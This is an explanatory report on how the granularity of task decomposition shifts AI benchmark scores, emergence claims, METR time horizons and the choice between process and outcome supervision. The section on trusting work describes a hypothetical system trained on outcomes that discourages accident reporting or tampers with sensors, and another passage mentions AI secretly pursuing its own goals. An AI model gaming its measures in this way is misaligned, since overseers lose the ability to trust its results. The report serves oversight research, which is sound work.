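# How the granularity of task decomposition changes conclusions in AI evaluation and oversight

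## What it means to split a task, and what is then scored

Task decomposition means dividing work into smaller parts. Its granularity is how finely the work is divided, from one undivided task to hundreds of small steps. AI developers divide work in the hope that a system will handle small pieces better than large ones, and evaluators divide it because small pieces are easier to score. An AI system can look competent or nearly useless on the same work, depending on the size of the pieces evaluators score.

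### Two agents and ten tasks

Suppose two agents, meaning AI systems that carry out work on their own over many actions, attempt the same ten tasks, each with five steps. Agent X completes four steps of every task. Agent Y completes all five steps of half the tasks and none of the rest. X leads by 80% to 50% if the score is the share of steps completed (40 against 25 out of 50), but Y leads by 50% to 0% if the score is the share of tasks finished.

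The counts are correct, but which one matters depends on what an unfinished task is worth. X is the better hire if each task is a batch of five letters to translate, because X has translated forty letters, but if each task is a tax return with five sections, X has filed no returns.

A score like this depends on three decisions. The unit of execution is the size of the piece an agent receives at one time. The unit of scoring is the size of the piece that is marked separately. The aggregation rule combines the marks into one result; it may be a plain mean, or a weakest-link rule, under which one failed part fails the whole. Each can change independently of the other two, but they are easy to confuse because "breaking the task down" can describe any of them.

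So far both agents have worked end-to-end, without help between steps. Suppose Y fails its five bad tasks because it gets the first step wrong and every later step depends on it. An evaluator could instead give the agents one step at a time, supplying the correct result of the previous step each time. Researchers call such a result a gold input and use it to find where in a chain of steps the errors arise. Y now fails only the five first steps, so it gets 45 of 50 steps right, or 90%. X stays at 80%, because the results feeding its one bad step per task were already correct. The score is still the mean over steps, but Y has overtaken X.

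In the next version, the agents again work end to end and the score is still the mean, but marks are given for larger pieces of each task. Steps one to three form one stage, steps four and five form another, and a stage counts only if everything in it is right. X misses one step in every task, so it fails one of the two stages each time and completes 10 of 20. Y also completes 10, so the agents tie.

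The rule can move the result too, with all fifty step marks left as they are. *TheAgentCompany* (2024), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) built around office work, uses a compromise between partial credit, which rewards the finished parts of an unfinished task, and all-or-nothing marking:

S_partial = 0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × S_full

Here S_full is 1 for a finished task and 0 otherwise. X gets 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, on every task. Y gets full marks on half the tasks and nothing on the others, so it averages 50% and leads. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark of work on websites, also has a partial score, but it counts a check as failed whenever a check it depends on has failed. Under that rule X would keep its 80% if it always missed the last step, but would fall to 0% if it always missed a first step that the other four depended on.

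| How the evaluator hands over and counts the work | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, mean over steps | 80% | 50% |
| End-to-end, mean over stages | 50% | 50% |
| End-to-end, half for points and half for finishing (*TheAgentCompany*) | 40% | 50% |
| End-to-end, mean over whole tasks | 0% | 50% |
| One step at a time with gold inputs, mean over steps | 80% | 90% |

When the work is end-to-end, Y gets the same score under every counting rule, because it completes either all of a task or none of it. The rules differ in how they credit partly finished tasks, so the more of these an agent leaves, the more its score depends on the evaluator's choices.

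The same reversal occurs in real benchmarks. In *HealthAdminBench*, Bedi, Welch and colleagues (2026) tested seven agent set-ups on 135 hospital-administration tasks, such as requesting an insurer's approval for a treatment, and divided the tasks into 1,698 subtasks. Claude Opus 4.6, using its developer's computer-use tools, finished the most tasks, 36.3%. GPT-5.4, also using its developer's tools, passed the most subtasks, 82.8%, but finished only 26.7% of the tasks. Bedi and colleagues measure success by the whole task because a small omission can invalidate an entire submission, which seems right for insurance paperwork. Other reversals are too small to support a conclusion. In *Bank-World* (2026), a test on banking workflows, Claude Opus had the most full passes on multi-turn tasks, while Gemini had the highest mean score from one of two AI judges, by 0.005 over 25 tasks.

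Scores can differ far more between scoring rules than between agents. In *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) had agents research a subject on the live web and turn the findings into a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. They divided each of 110 tasks into checkpoints and each checkpoint into small checks, about 25 per task, then scored the same output four ways. The best agent, Perplexity's Comet, got everything right on 2.7% of tasks and completed 35.4% of checkpoints. Its average share of checks passed was 70.0% when every checkpoint in a task had equal weight, and 64.7% when every check did. Both averages use the same check results, so the 5.3-point difference comes entirely from the weighting.

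### Where the question arose

In agent benchmarks, whole-task scores give little information about agents that mostly fail. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) points out that an agent that completes eight of ten subtasks scores zero, the same as an agent that completes one, and proposes a score that weights each subtask by its importance. In *MacAgentBench* (2026), two versions of the UI-TARS model each finished 1.4% of 140 tasks that spanned several desktop applications, or about two tasks each, but the larger version scored 12.9% on checkpoints and the smaller 8.9%. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) traces the shift toward partial credit through the earlier benchmarks AgentBoard, which added hand-written subgoals to its success rate, and WebCanvas, which gives credit for key states an agent reaches on the way.

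Partial credit can reward work that never gets finished, so *Mind2Act World* (2026), a robotics benchmark, reports both a success rate and a progress score. Not every benchmark has both kinds of measure. PaperBench, for example, tests whether agents can replicate research papers. *AgentTime* (2026), which lists what the graders of several current benchmarks return, reports that PaperBench has a weighted score but no pass mark, while OSWorld 2.0 has both a checkpoint score and a pass mark (every checkpoint met).

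A second group of researchers came to the question of granularity by training reward models. A reward model is an AI model that learns to score outputs from examples that already have feedback. Developers then use its scores to train another model or to pick the best of many answers. Outcome supervision gives feedback on the final answer only, while process supervision gives feedback on each intermediate step, as when an examiner marks the working in a maths exam. The resulting models are called outcome reward models and process reward models.

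Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first thorough comparison of the two in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using grade-school maths. They counted wrong answers separately from right answers with wrong working, because checking the final answer can't reveal errors in the working when the answer is right. In the best earlier system for which they had figures, 14.0% of the solutions with a right answer contained at least one bad step. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to harder problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, with about 800,000 human labels on single steps.

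The definitions vary slightly between works. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, classifies reward models by how much of an answer they score at once, whereas Lightman and colleagues classify them by the feedback used in training. The two classifications usually agree, but they differ for the outcome reward model that Uesato and colleagues trained, which scores every step even though its training labels recorded only whether the final answer was correct. From here on, this report names reward models by their training feedback.

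The third origin is a worry about how to supervise work that is too large or too difficult for one person to judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. It proposes that a person split a hard question into easier subquestions, pass these to copies of an AI system, and combine the answers. The system then learns to imitate this whole process, which makes the copies better helpers in the next round. The experiments used a hand-written algorithm to split five toy problems, so they do not show whether people can split real work this way.

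Factored cognition means solving a problem by splitting it into many small parts, each of which a person or machine can do with little knowledge of the rest. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment about what would still be out of reach for a person who had fifteen minutes to answer a question and could delegate to a hundred fast copies of themselves. Each copy also has fifteen minutes and, in a further step, a hundred copies of its own. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) gives an everyday example. Someone deciding whether to take iron supplements could search for studies, check whether each one was a randomised trial and whether its subjects resembled the person asking, discard those that failed either check, and summarise the rest. A different helper could do each of these steps without knowing what the others were for.

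Factored oversight applies the same division to checking. Separate judges assess separate parts of a piece of work, and someone combines their verdicts, as when an audit firm sends one accountant to each department of a company. *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation* (2026) used AI judges to grade attempted replications of research papers against a long list of criteria. Agreement with expert graders was 0.612 when one judge decided the whole list, and 0.655 when separate calls to the same model decided four criteria each. A single judge with the larger computing budget reached 0.628, so extra computation does not account for all of the gain. Each call still received the full submission, so the study divided the verdicts but not the evidence, which is a milder division than in the audit example.

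Researchers still disagree about whether oversight by parts can work for very difficult questions. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute note that most existing proposals for supervising very capable AI split the task in some way. They doubt that these proposals can yet handle research whose parts depend on one another.

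### Why no division is neutral

Reasoning has no natural dividing points, so someone has to choose where each step ends. *TRACES* (2026) finds four main methods: cutting by word or sentence, cutting at line breaks or similar marks, cutting according to the model's behaviour as it writes, and asking a model to divide the text afterwards. It finds no consensus on what a reasoning step is. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) adds that a badly placed cut can make a reward model give a sound step a lower score.

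Lightman and colleagues treat each line of a solution as a step. To make the steps easy to separate, they first trained the model that wrote the solutions to put each one on its own line, so the choice of scoring unit changed the form of the work. They score a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct, which makes the score depend on the number of steps. Ten lines at 98% each give 82%. If the same argument is spread over twenty lines at 98% each, the score falls to 67%, though the reasoning is no worse. Taking the lowest step score instead would give 98% both times. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge the slight bias against longer solutions, but it did little harm in their test. The product picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems and the minimum for 77.6%, a difference of three problems in 500. This result is reassuring for solutions written in one style,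 but would be less so for a comparison between a terse model and a long-winded one.

The choice of what to score matters as much as where the task is split. Some checkpoints in *MacAgentBench* verify that an agent has left existing files alone. This is a sensible check, but an agent that achieves nothing passes it, and one set-up that finished no tasks still earned a small score. Gill and colleagues judged one slide deck practically unusable, although it passed 59% of its checks. Its checkpoint score was 14%, but a reader who saw only the 59% step score would have expected a rough draft.

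Splitting a task can also hide how its parts depend on each other. If a company moves a debt from one department's books to another's between two accountants' visits, each accountant may find clean accounts because nobody was assigned to check the transfer. Agents can miss such dependencies while doing a task. When Bedi and colleagues read failed attempts, they often found that an agent had left the patient's record without a detail that the insurer's form would later require. Each screen looked manageable by itself, but the agents needed to carry information from one to the other, and they rarely went back for what they had missed.

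Verdicts can depend on each other, just as tasks can. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers, each offering evidence that a new AI system is not secretly pursuing goals of its own. Ten reviewers, each reading one paper, might rightly find every paper sound. But if all ten papers rest on the same unproven assumption, together they are much weaker evidence than ten independent findings. Whoever combines the reviews has to know that the papers share this assumption, which no reviewer who read only one of them could have reported.

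What counts as a step or a task depends on how a paper divides the work. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a step is a line of algebra. In *WebArena-Pro*, a step is one action by the agent, which has a budget of 50. For Gill and colleagues, it is an item on the marker's list, such as whether a heading is in bold italics, and the full task would take a person more than two hours. Uesato and colleagues' full task is a school word problem with a whole-number answer, which is smaller than many subtasks in agent benchmarks. Two systems that each get 80% of their steps right may therefore have very little in common.

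## How the unit of scoring shapes a capability score

An agent that gets almost every step right can still fail most of its tasks. Suppose a task has n steps that must all succeed, and the agent has the same chance p of getting each one right, regardless of what happened before. Its chance of finishing the task is pⁿ. Over 100 steps, an agent with 99% accuracy per step finishes 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of its tasks, while an agent with 99.9% accuracy finishes 90%. Scoring whole tasks instead of steps widens the gap between the two agents from 0.9 points to more than 53.

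Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the longest task an agent can finish with a given chance s:

H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. At 99.5% the task can be 138 steps long, and at 99.9% it can be 693. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task the agent can finish. Steady growth in task length can therefore look like stagnation on a benchmark of short questions, where a rise from 99% to 99.5% is hard to see. Sinha and colleagues think this partly explains the impression that AI progress is slowing.

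Accuracy per step also depends on how the evaluator divides the task. If an agent completes a task 90% of the time and the evaluator divides it into four equally hard steps, accuracy per step is the fourth root of 0.9, or 97.4%. The same agent would score 99.0% per step with ten steps and 99.9% with a hundred.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

This arithmetic was central to a debate about whether large language models acquire abilities suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. On some tasks, scores stayed near zero as models grew, then rose sharply. Extending the curve for small models could not have predicted the rise, which worried safety researchers because a dangerous ability might appear in the same way.

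In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo proposed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring had produced the sudden jumps in capability scores. A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a digit or part of a word. The chance of getting each token right might rise smoothly as models grow, but the score could still jump if a five-token answer earns a mark only when all five tokens are right.

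| Chance that each token is right | Answers exactly right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 4 |
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1 |
| 95% | 77% | 0.25 |

On a test of 100 questions, the model in the top row would almost certainly score zero, and so would quite a few models between the first two rows. The ability seems to appear suddenly in the middle column, but the values in the right-hand column, from the same models, fall steadily.

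Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the choice of scoring rule can make abilities seem to emerge suddenly as models grow. Four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. As model size increased, exact-answer scores jumped, but scores based on the number of wrong tokens in the same outputs improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance on exact answers, so its earlier score of zero came from having too few questions. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules: exact match, and a multiple-choice rule that gives full marks if the model puts the most probability on the right option and nothing otherwise. The researchers also produced apparent emergent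 abilities in image models by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

The token model assumes that errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this is false, but the predicted curves have roughly the right shape. The rescoring is the stronger evidence because it doesn't rely on this assumption and leaves the models' outputs unchanged.

The smooth score is not necessarily the right one to use. Niroula relays a reply from Jason Wei, who led the 2022 paper, that exactness matters in arithmetic. If a model answers 390 when asked for 250 plus 130, two of the three digits are correct but the answer is still wrong. Niroula adds that most problems people care about, such as medical diagnosis, similarly leave little room for small errors. Wei's *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* gives as its first reason for taking emergence seriously that small models' curves do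 not easily predict it. Predictability seems to be the main issue. A smooth curve for a fine-grained score is of little help unless developers can use small models' scores to predict when exact answers will start to appear. If they can, the jump will not surprise them, however steep it is.

Later work has made some progress towards such predictions. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two methods. PassUntil, by Hu and colleagues, measures very small success rates precisely enough to predict from small models how likely a larger one is to solve a given problem. Snell and colleagues give smaller models extra training on a task, which moves the point at which the ability appears, and use that shift to forecast when the ability will appear.

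But some jumps remain even with finer scoring. Du and colleagues plotted ability against pretraining loss (how badly a model predicts text) instead of model size. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their conclusion that "continuous metrics cannot eliminate the observed tipping point." *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes during training in several measures that have no pass mark, including word length and vocabulary. Because these changes occur within one model's training, they are only indirect evidence about differences between small and large models. Schaeffer and colleagues explained many of the jumps reported by 2022, but did not show that abilities never appear suddenly.

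The choice of threshold even affects the order in which abilities seem to appear. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compared that order across 36 pairs of models. When an ability counts as having appeared once a model scores 50%, the average rank correlation between the orders is 0.86 (1 would be perfect agreement). When the threshold is instead half of the model's own best score, the correlation drops to 0.53.

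### Time horizons and the half-life of an agent

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, makes task length part of the result. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine-learning research, that take skilled people between a second and 30 hours. They timed people on most of the tasks and estimated times for the rest. Each agent attempted each task about eight times, and each attempt was scored as a pass or a fail. For each agent, they fitted a curve of success against human time. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has newer measurements from a larger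 set of tasks.

The minutes in a horizon measure human working time. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) warns against reading a horizon as the time an AI can work independently.

A horizon still depends on what counts as a pass. Seven of the tasks are eight-hour research problems scored on a continuous scale, and Kwa and colleagues set the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. When they used raw scores instead of pass marks, the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly two hours, compared with 59 minutes in the main analysis. They think the longer figure is too generous, because an average score of 50% is easier to reach than matching a person half the time.

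The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested a simple reason why success falls with length. Perhaps an agent has a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, given that it has got that far. This is the pⁿ formula with very small steps. Success then decays as radioactive atoms do, and the time horizon T₅₀ is a half-life:

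success on a task of length t = (1/2)^(t ÷ T₅₀)

Setting the left side to 0.8 and taking logarithms shows that the agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks ln(0.8) ÷ ln(0.5), or 0.32, times as long as its 50% horizon. For 99%, the ratio is ln(0.99) ÷ ln(0.5), or 0.0145. An agent with a one-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of 19-minute tasks, but would reach 99% only on tasks of about 52 seconds.

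If Ord's model were right, it wouldn't matter how evaluators divide a task. A 60-minute task would have the same chance of success whether they treated it as one piece, as six ten-minute pieces, or as one twenty-minute piece and forty one-minute pieces. Doubling a task's length would always square the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work would have a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

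Ord laid his curves over the METR charts for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two. He compared them by eye and called for a proper statistical test. The 80% horizons differed slightly from his model's prediction that they would be a third of the 50% horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon, and Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons across the AI models they tested. Human results differed much more from Ord's model. People succeeded about half the time at an hour and a half, which implies 6% at twelve hours, but their success rate there was still above 20%.

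Hamilton (2026) ran a fuller comparison with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for modelling survival:

success = exp(−(t ÷ s)ᵏ)

The parameter s sets the time scale, and k sets how the hazard changes during the task. The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, with values of 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models, and a k of about 0.37 for people. This persuaded Ord to give up the constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). The change matters most when tasks require high reliability. With k at 0.6, an agent with a one-hour horizon reaches 80% success on nine-minute tasks, but 99% only on tasks of about three seconds.

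Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fits no better overall than METR's, doing better for seven models and worse for seven. The curves nearly coincide between 20% and 80% success but diverge at the extremes, where Ord notes that the Weibull's 99% horizon is one-twentieth of the one from METR's curve. Hamilton estimates that telling them apart there would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, and METR has about 230. A 99% horizon is therefore currently an extrapolation, and its value depends mainly on the choice of curve.

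Even the 50% horizon depends on the shape of the fitted curve. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours, although its estimated horizon was 59 minutes. It had failed every task between two and four hours, which lowered the whole curve. In a March note on modelling choices, METR (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours. When the analyst changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell to 9 hours, even though its results had improved. The occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve and moved its midpoint towards longer tasks. Without them, the curve was steeper and the 80% horizon nearly doubled.

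### Whether errors are independent

Multiplying step accuracies is valid only if an error at one step doesn't change the odds of an error at the next. Neither agent X nor agent Y, from the ten five-step tasks at the start, meets this condition. X gets 80% of its steps right, so with independent errors it would finish 0.8⁵, or 33%, of its tasks. It finishes none because it makes exactly one error in each. Y gets 50% of its steps right, which would imply a 3% success rate, but it finishes half its tasks because all its errors are in the other half. An agent with 99% step accuracy on 100-step tasks could have any success rate from zero to 99%. The rate is zero if every attempt contains one error, and 99% if one attempt in a hundred contains all the errors.

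Real failures also cluster. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that in 83% of cases in METR's data, an agent's repeated attempts at a task either all passed or all failed. If the attempts had been independent, this would have happened about 60% of the time. Evidently, tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI.

A falling curve does not by itself show that the hazard is falling, as Ord warned in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success per hour, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. Each task's hazard is constant. Success on one-hour tasks averages 50%. On two-hour tasks it averages 41%, the mean of 81% and 1%, whereas it would be 25% if all tasks had the same constant hazard. An analyst who saw only the averages would wrongly conclude that agents become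 less likely to fail as they work through a task.

Zhao proves more generally that no horizon curve of METR's type or the Weibull type can rule out a hazard that rises within each task. Repeated attempts at the same task can help detect one. In the example, the chance that two attempts at the same one-hour task both succeed is the average of 0.9² and 0.1², again 41%. With constant hazards, two successes on one task are exactly as likely as one success on a task twice as long. If hazards rise within tasks, two successes are as likely as one success on a task less than twice as long.

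In the newer of METR's two data releases, the match for a typical leading model came at about 1.4 times the length. Zhao found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard. For the five leading models in the older release, attempts made at different times suggested a rising hazard. The newer data are less clear, because the sign of a rising hazard disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times. The method also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task continued for another hour, which would be wrong if longer tasks are harder from the start. Ord's constant hazard may well be false, but the METR curves do not show that agents become less likely to fail as they work through a task.

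The formula underestimates an agent that notices and corrects its mistakes. If the agent repairs nine errors in ten in time, an accuracy of 99% per step works like 99.9%, and success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by the later o1. GPT-4 got stuck repeating a failed action in 12 of its runs, and o1 in only 2. In one successful recovery, Claude 3.5 Sonnet added code in the wrong place, botched several attempts to move it, and finally rewrote the whole file. Strict step-by-step scoring would have counted a series of failures there, even though the agent recovered.

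To see what happens during a long task, Sinha and colleagues built one so simple that only its length could make it hard. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model needed no plan or outside knowledge. The researchers tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had them answer without writing out their reasoning.

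All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had an error-free total less than half the time. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would produce that result, but the model had started near 100%, so its per-turn accuracy must have fallen. Sinha and colleagues confirmed this by scoring each turn separately, counting an addition as correct if it followed from the model's previous total, even when that total was wrong.

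To find the cause, they edited the conversation history so that the models' earlier answers were either all correct or included a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. The researchers call this tendency to make more mistakes after seeing one's own "self-conditioning". Models with over 200 billion parameters lost little accuracy to length when the history was error-free, but they were just as susceptible to past errors.

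A perfect history is a set of gold inputs, and it raised these models' accuracy on later steps. Someone who measured each step's accuracy with gold inputs and multiplied the results would therefore have overestimated how well the models do on their own.

The effect may be specific to one way of running models. Qwen3 models with "thinking" turned on, which reason at length before they answer, were as accurate at turn 100 with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. Removing old turns from the context helped the other models, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

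In a last experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave models many words in a single turn and measured how many they could add with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Taking a majority vote over several answers helped only a little. If errors are independent, those limits correspond to 99.99% accuracy per addition for GPT-5 and 99.81% for Gemini, a gap that most benchmarks would miss. These were the leading models of 2025, and the researchers say that skill at such a task is necessary but not sufficient for long practical work. A running total is also an unusually harsh test, since one error makes every later total wrong and the scoring gives no credit for correcting it.

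### When pooling tasks reverses a ranking

Changing the mix of tasks behind an average can reverse a ranking, even when everyone agrees on how each attempt was scored. Suppose agent A succeeds on 9 of 10 short tasks and 30 of 90 long ones, while agent B succeeds on 72 of 90 short tasks and 2 of 10 long ones. A is better at short tasks, by 90% to 80%, and at long tasks, by 33% to 20%. But overall, A succeeds in 39 of 100 attempts and B in 74.

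Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. A's total is low because 90 of its tasks were long, and B's is high because 90 of its tasks were short. If both agents had the same mix, A would lead whatever the mix was:

| Tasks given | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A: 10 short, 90 long; B: 90 short, 10 long | 39% | 74% |
| Both: 10 short, 90 long | 39% | 26% |
| Both: 50 short, 50 long | 62% | 50% |
| Both: 90 short, 10 long | 84% | 74% |

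When both agents are scored on the same mix of the two groups, each overall score is an average of that agent's two success rates, with the same weights for both agents. An agent with the higher success rate in each group therefore has the higher overall score.

The reversal happens with real data. *Probability Reversal and the Disjunction Effect in Reasoning Systems* (2017) gives the results of two medical studies. One treatment succeeded for 81 of 87 patients (93%) in the first study and 192 of 263 (73%) in the second. The other succeeded for 234 of 270 (87%) and 55 of 80 (69%). The first treatment had the higher success rate in both studies but the lower rate when the results were combined, 78% to 83%.

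Success rates from everyday use can mislead because people tend to bring their hardest work to the system they trust most, so the better system can easily have the lower success rate. A fixed benchmark largely avoids this problem because every agent attempts the same tasks. The problem can return if the evaluator divides steps passed by steps attempted. An agent that gives up early attempts only the opening steps, while one that keeps going also attempts the harder steps near the end, which may lower its average.

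Which figure to use depends on the decision. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) notes that either the aggregate or the separate cases can be the sensible guide. Someone choosing an agent for a long task should look at the results for long tasks, where A is better. Someone who wants to know how many of last month's requests succeeded needs the pooled count.

A fair comparison also requires grouping tasks by a measure that the agents cannot affect, such as human working time, which is fixed before any agent starts. Agents can affect the number of steps a run takes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) observes that repeated failures can turn a twenty-operation task into one of eighty. Sorting usage records by step count would therefore place a clumsy agent's short tasks among the long ones and make its record on long tasks look better than it is.

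## When judging the steps can stand in for judging the whole

Scoring an agent after it has finished can mislead the evaluator, but it doesn't change the agent. When developers use scores to train a system, its behaviour depends on whether they score steps or final results. Rewarding steps encourages steps that people approve of, while rewarding final results encourages whatever produces them.

### Two reasons to trust a piece of work

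Ought argues for process supervision by asking why people trust work whose result they have not yet seen. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work before it was deployed because its plan and modules were well understood. Archaeologists cannot look up the date of the first stone tools, but they trust their estimate because they can explain how they dated the surrounding sediment.

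Some outcomes arrive too late to be used for training an AI system. A developer can check thousands of predictions about the next 30 minutes against what happened, but can't wait 30 years to check each prediction about a vaccine's long-term effects. Ought worries that AI will therefore improve faster at holding people's attention than at policy or long-range planning. If people can split a long task into short pieces that make sense on their own, they can demonstrate and correct each piece without waiting for the outcome.

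The safety argument is that any measure of results is only a stand-in for what people want. Suppose a company trains a system to reduce the number of reported accidents. The training rewards preventing accidents and discouraging staff from reporting them equally, since both lower the number. Ought expects sufficiently capable systems to take whichever route is easier, even if it involves tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions. A supervisor who judges each proposed action by the reasons for it, before any result is known, gives no credit for a good number reached by bad means. The supervisor's understanding limits this protection, because a harmful step that looks sensible still gets rewarded.

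A system made of separate parts does not necessarily have steps that people can judge. MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi, has three neural networks, one of which predicts how a move changes the position. People may not be able to inspect those predictions, because training adjusted all three networks together to win games, and the network need not represent the game in any form a person would recognise.

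Ought concedes that developers will be strongly tempted to supervise outcomes rather than steps. They can almost always improve an overall metric by training a system's understandable parts together, but the parts then lose their separate meanings. In computer vision and language processing, end-to-end systems replaced structured ones and performed much better. Ought expects most practical systems to mix the two approaches, as WebGPT does. WebGPT answers questions in recognisable steps of searching, extracting and summarising, but learns its search strategy from ratings of the final answers.

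Judging outcomes also has advantages. A program can check a maths answer against a key instantly, but someone has to read every line to check the working. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, cite this extra work as a reason to ask whether step labels are necessary. Step labels also contain the labeller's errors. If a labeller misjudges 2% of steps at random, only 55% of 30-step solutions get a fully correct set of labels. Random errors partly cancel out over a large dataset, but shared biases do not. If labellers distrust an unfamiliar but valid method, they will mark it down every time and the system will learn to avoid it. MuZero reached expert level without any human games to imitate, whereas human players grading its moves would have passed on their own ideas of good play.

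Choosing between judging the steps and judging the result is easy when there is an answer key, as in school algebra, or when the result won't be known for decades, as with a 30-year forecast. It is harder when the result is easy to measure but the measure leaves something out, as with the accident reports.

### Whether totals are enough to learn from

Jia and colleagues ask the narrower question of whether a system that learns only from results needs far more examples than one that gets a mark for every step.

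In their setting, a task has H steps. At each step, the system is in some state, chooses an action and earns a reward that depends only on that state and action. The learner has to find a good policy (a rule for choosing actions) using only a fixed set of records of past attempts, made by an older policy. The records include the reward for every step under process supervision, but only the sum for each attempt under outcome supervision.

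The records help only if they cover the situations that a better policy would meet. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two possible actions at each, the state doesn't depend on earlier choices, and the old policy chose at random. Each choice the best policy makes appears in half the records, but its full sequence of 20 choices appears in about one record in a million. The coverage coefficient is therefore 2 when measured by steps, because the best policy makes each of its choices twice as often as the old one did, but 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, when measured by whole attempts.

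Step coverage is usually enough for a learner with step rewards. Researchers had commonly assumed that a learner with totals would need coverage of whole attempts, because each total belongs to a whole attempt. Jia and colleagues prove that step coverage is enough for this learner too. For any policy, the error in its estimated value is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R| ÷ δ) ÷ N)

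Here C is the step-coverage coefficient, N is the number of records, |R| is the number of reward functions the learner considers, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails.

The learner uses half the records to find step rewards whose sums match the recorded totals. It then fills in those rewards on the other half and applies any existing method that needs step rewards. A diner could work out a restaurant's prices in the same way from old bills that listed the dishes but gave only the totals, provided the bills included enough combinations of dishes. If the diner priced every starter £2 too high and every main course £2 too low, it would not matter, because every two-course meal would still have the right total. If only one starter were £2 too high, the totals for meals with that starter would reveal the mistake.

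Jia and colleagues say outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision "up to polynomial factors in horizon", where the horizon, H, is the number of steps. A polynomial factor grows like a fixed power of H. Solving the formula for N gives a number of records proportional to H³, which is a factor of 1,000 for ten steps and a million for a hundred. An exponential factor such as 2^H, which the theorem rules out, would also be about 1,000 for ten steps but about 10³⁰ for a hundred. The polynomial gap could still be large enough to decide a developer's budget, although H³ is an upper limit and the number of records needed may be much lower.

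The guarantee is also weaker for language models than it first appears. A language model's state is normally all the text so far. The last state therefore contains the whole attempt, and covering every state means covering every complete text. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they apply their result to a common method of training on human preferences. The bound still holds in that case but guarantees little, because C can be extremely large. The bound is more informative for a robot whose next move depends on its position and not on how it got there.

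The theorem assumes that every recorded reward is correct and that the total is the exact sum of the step rewards, so bad working lowers the total. Under a real answer key, however, a right answer with bad working gets full marks. The theorem therefore cannot settle the safety argument, which is about measures that miss something people care about. The theorem also covers only fixed records, not systems that collect new attempts as they learn, which Jia and colleagues leave to future work.

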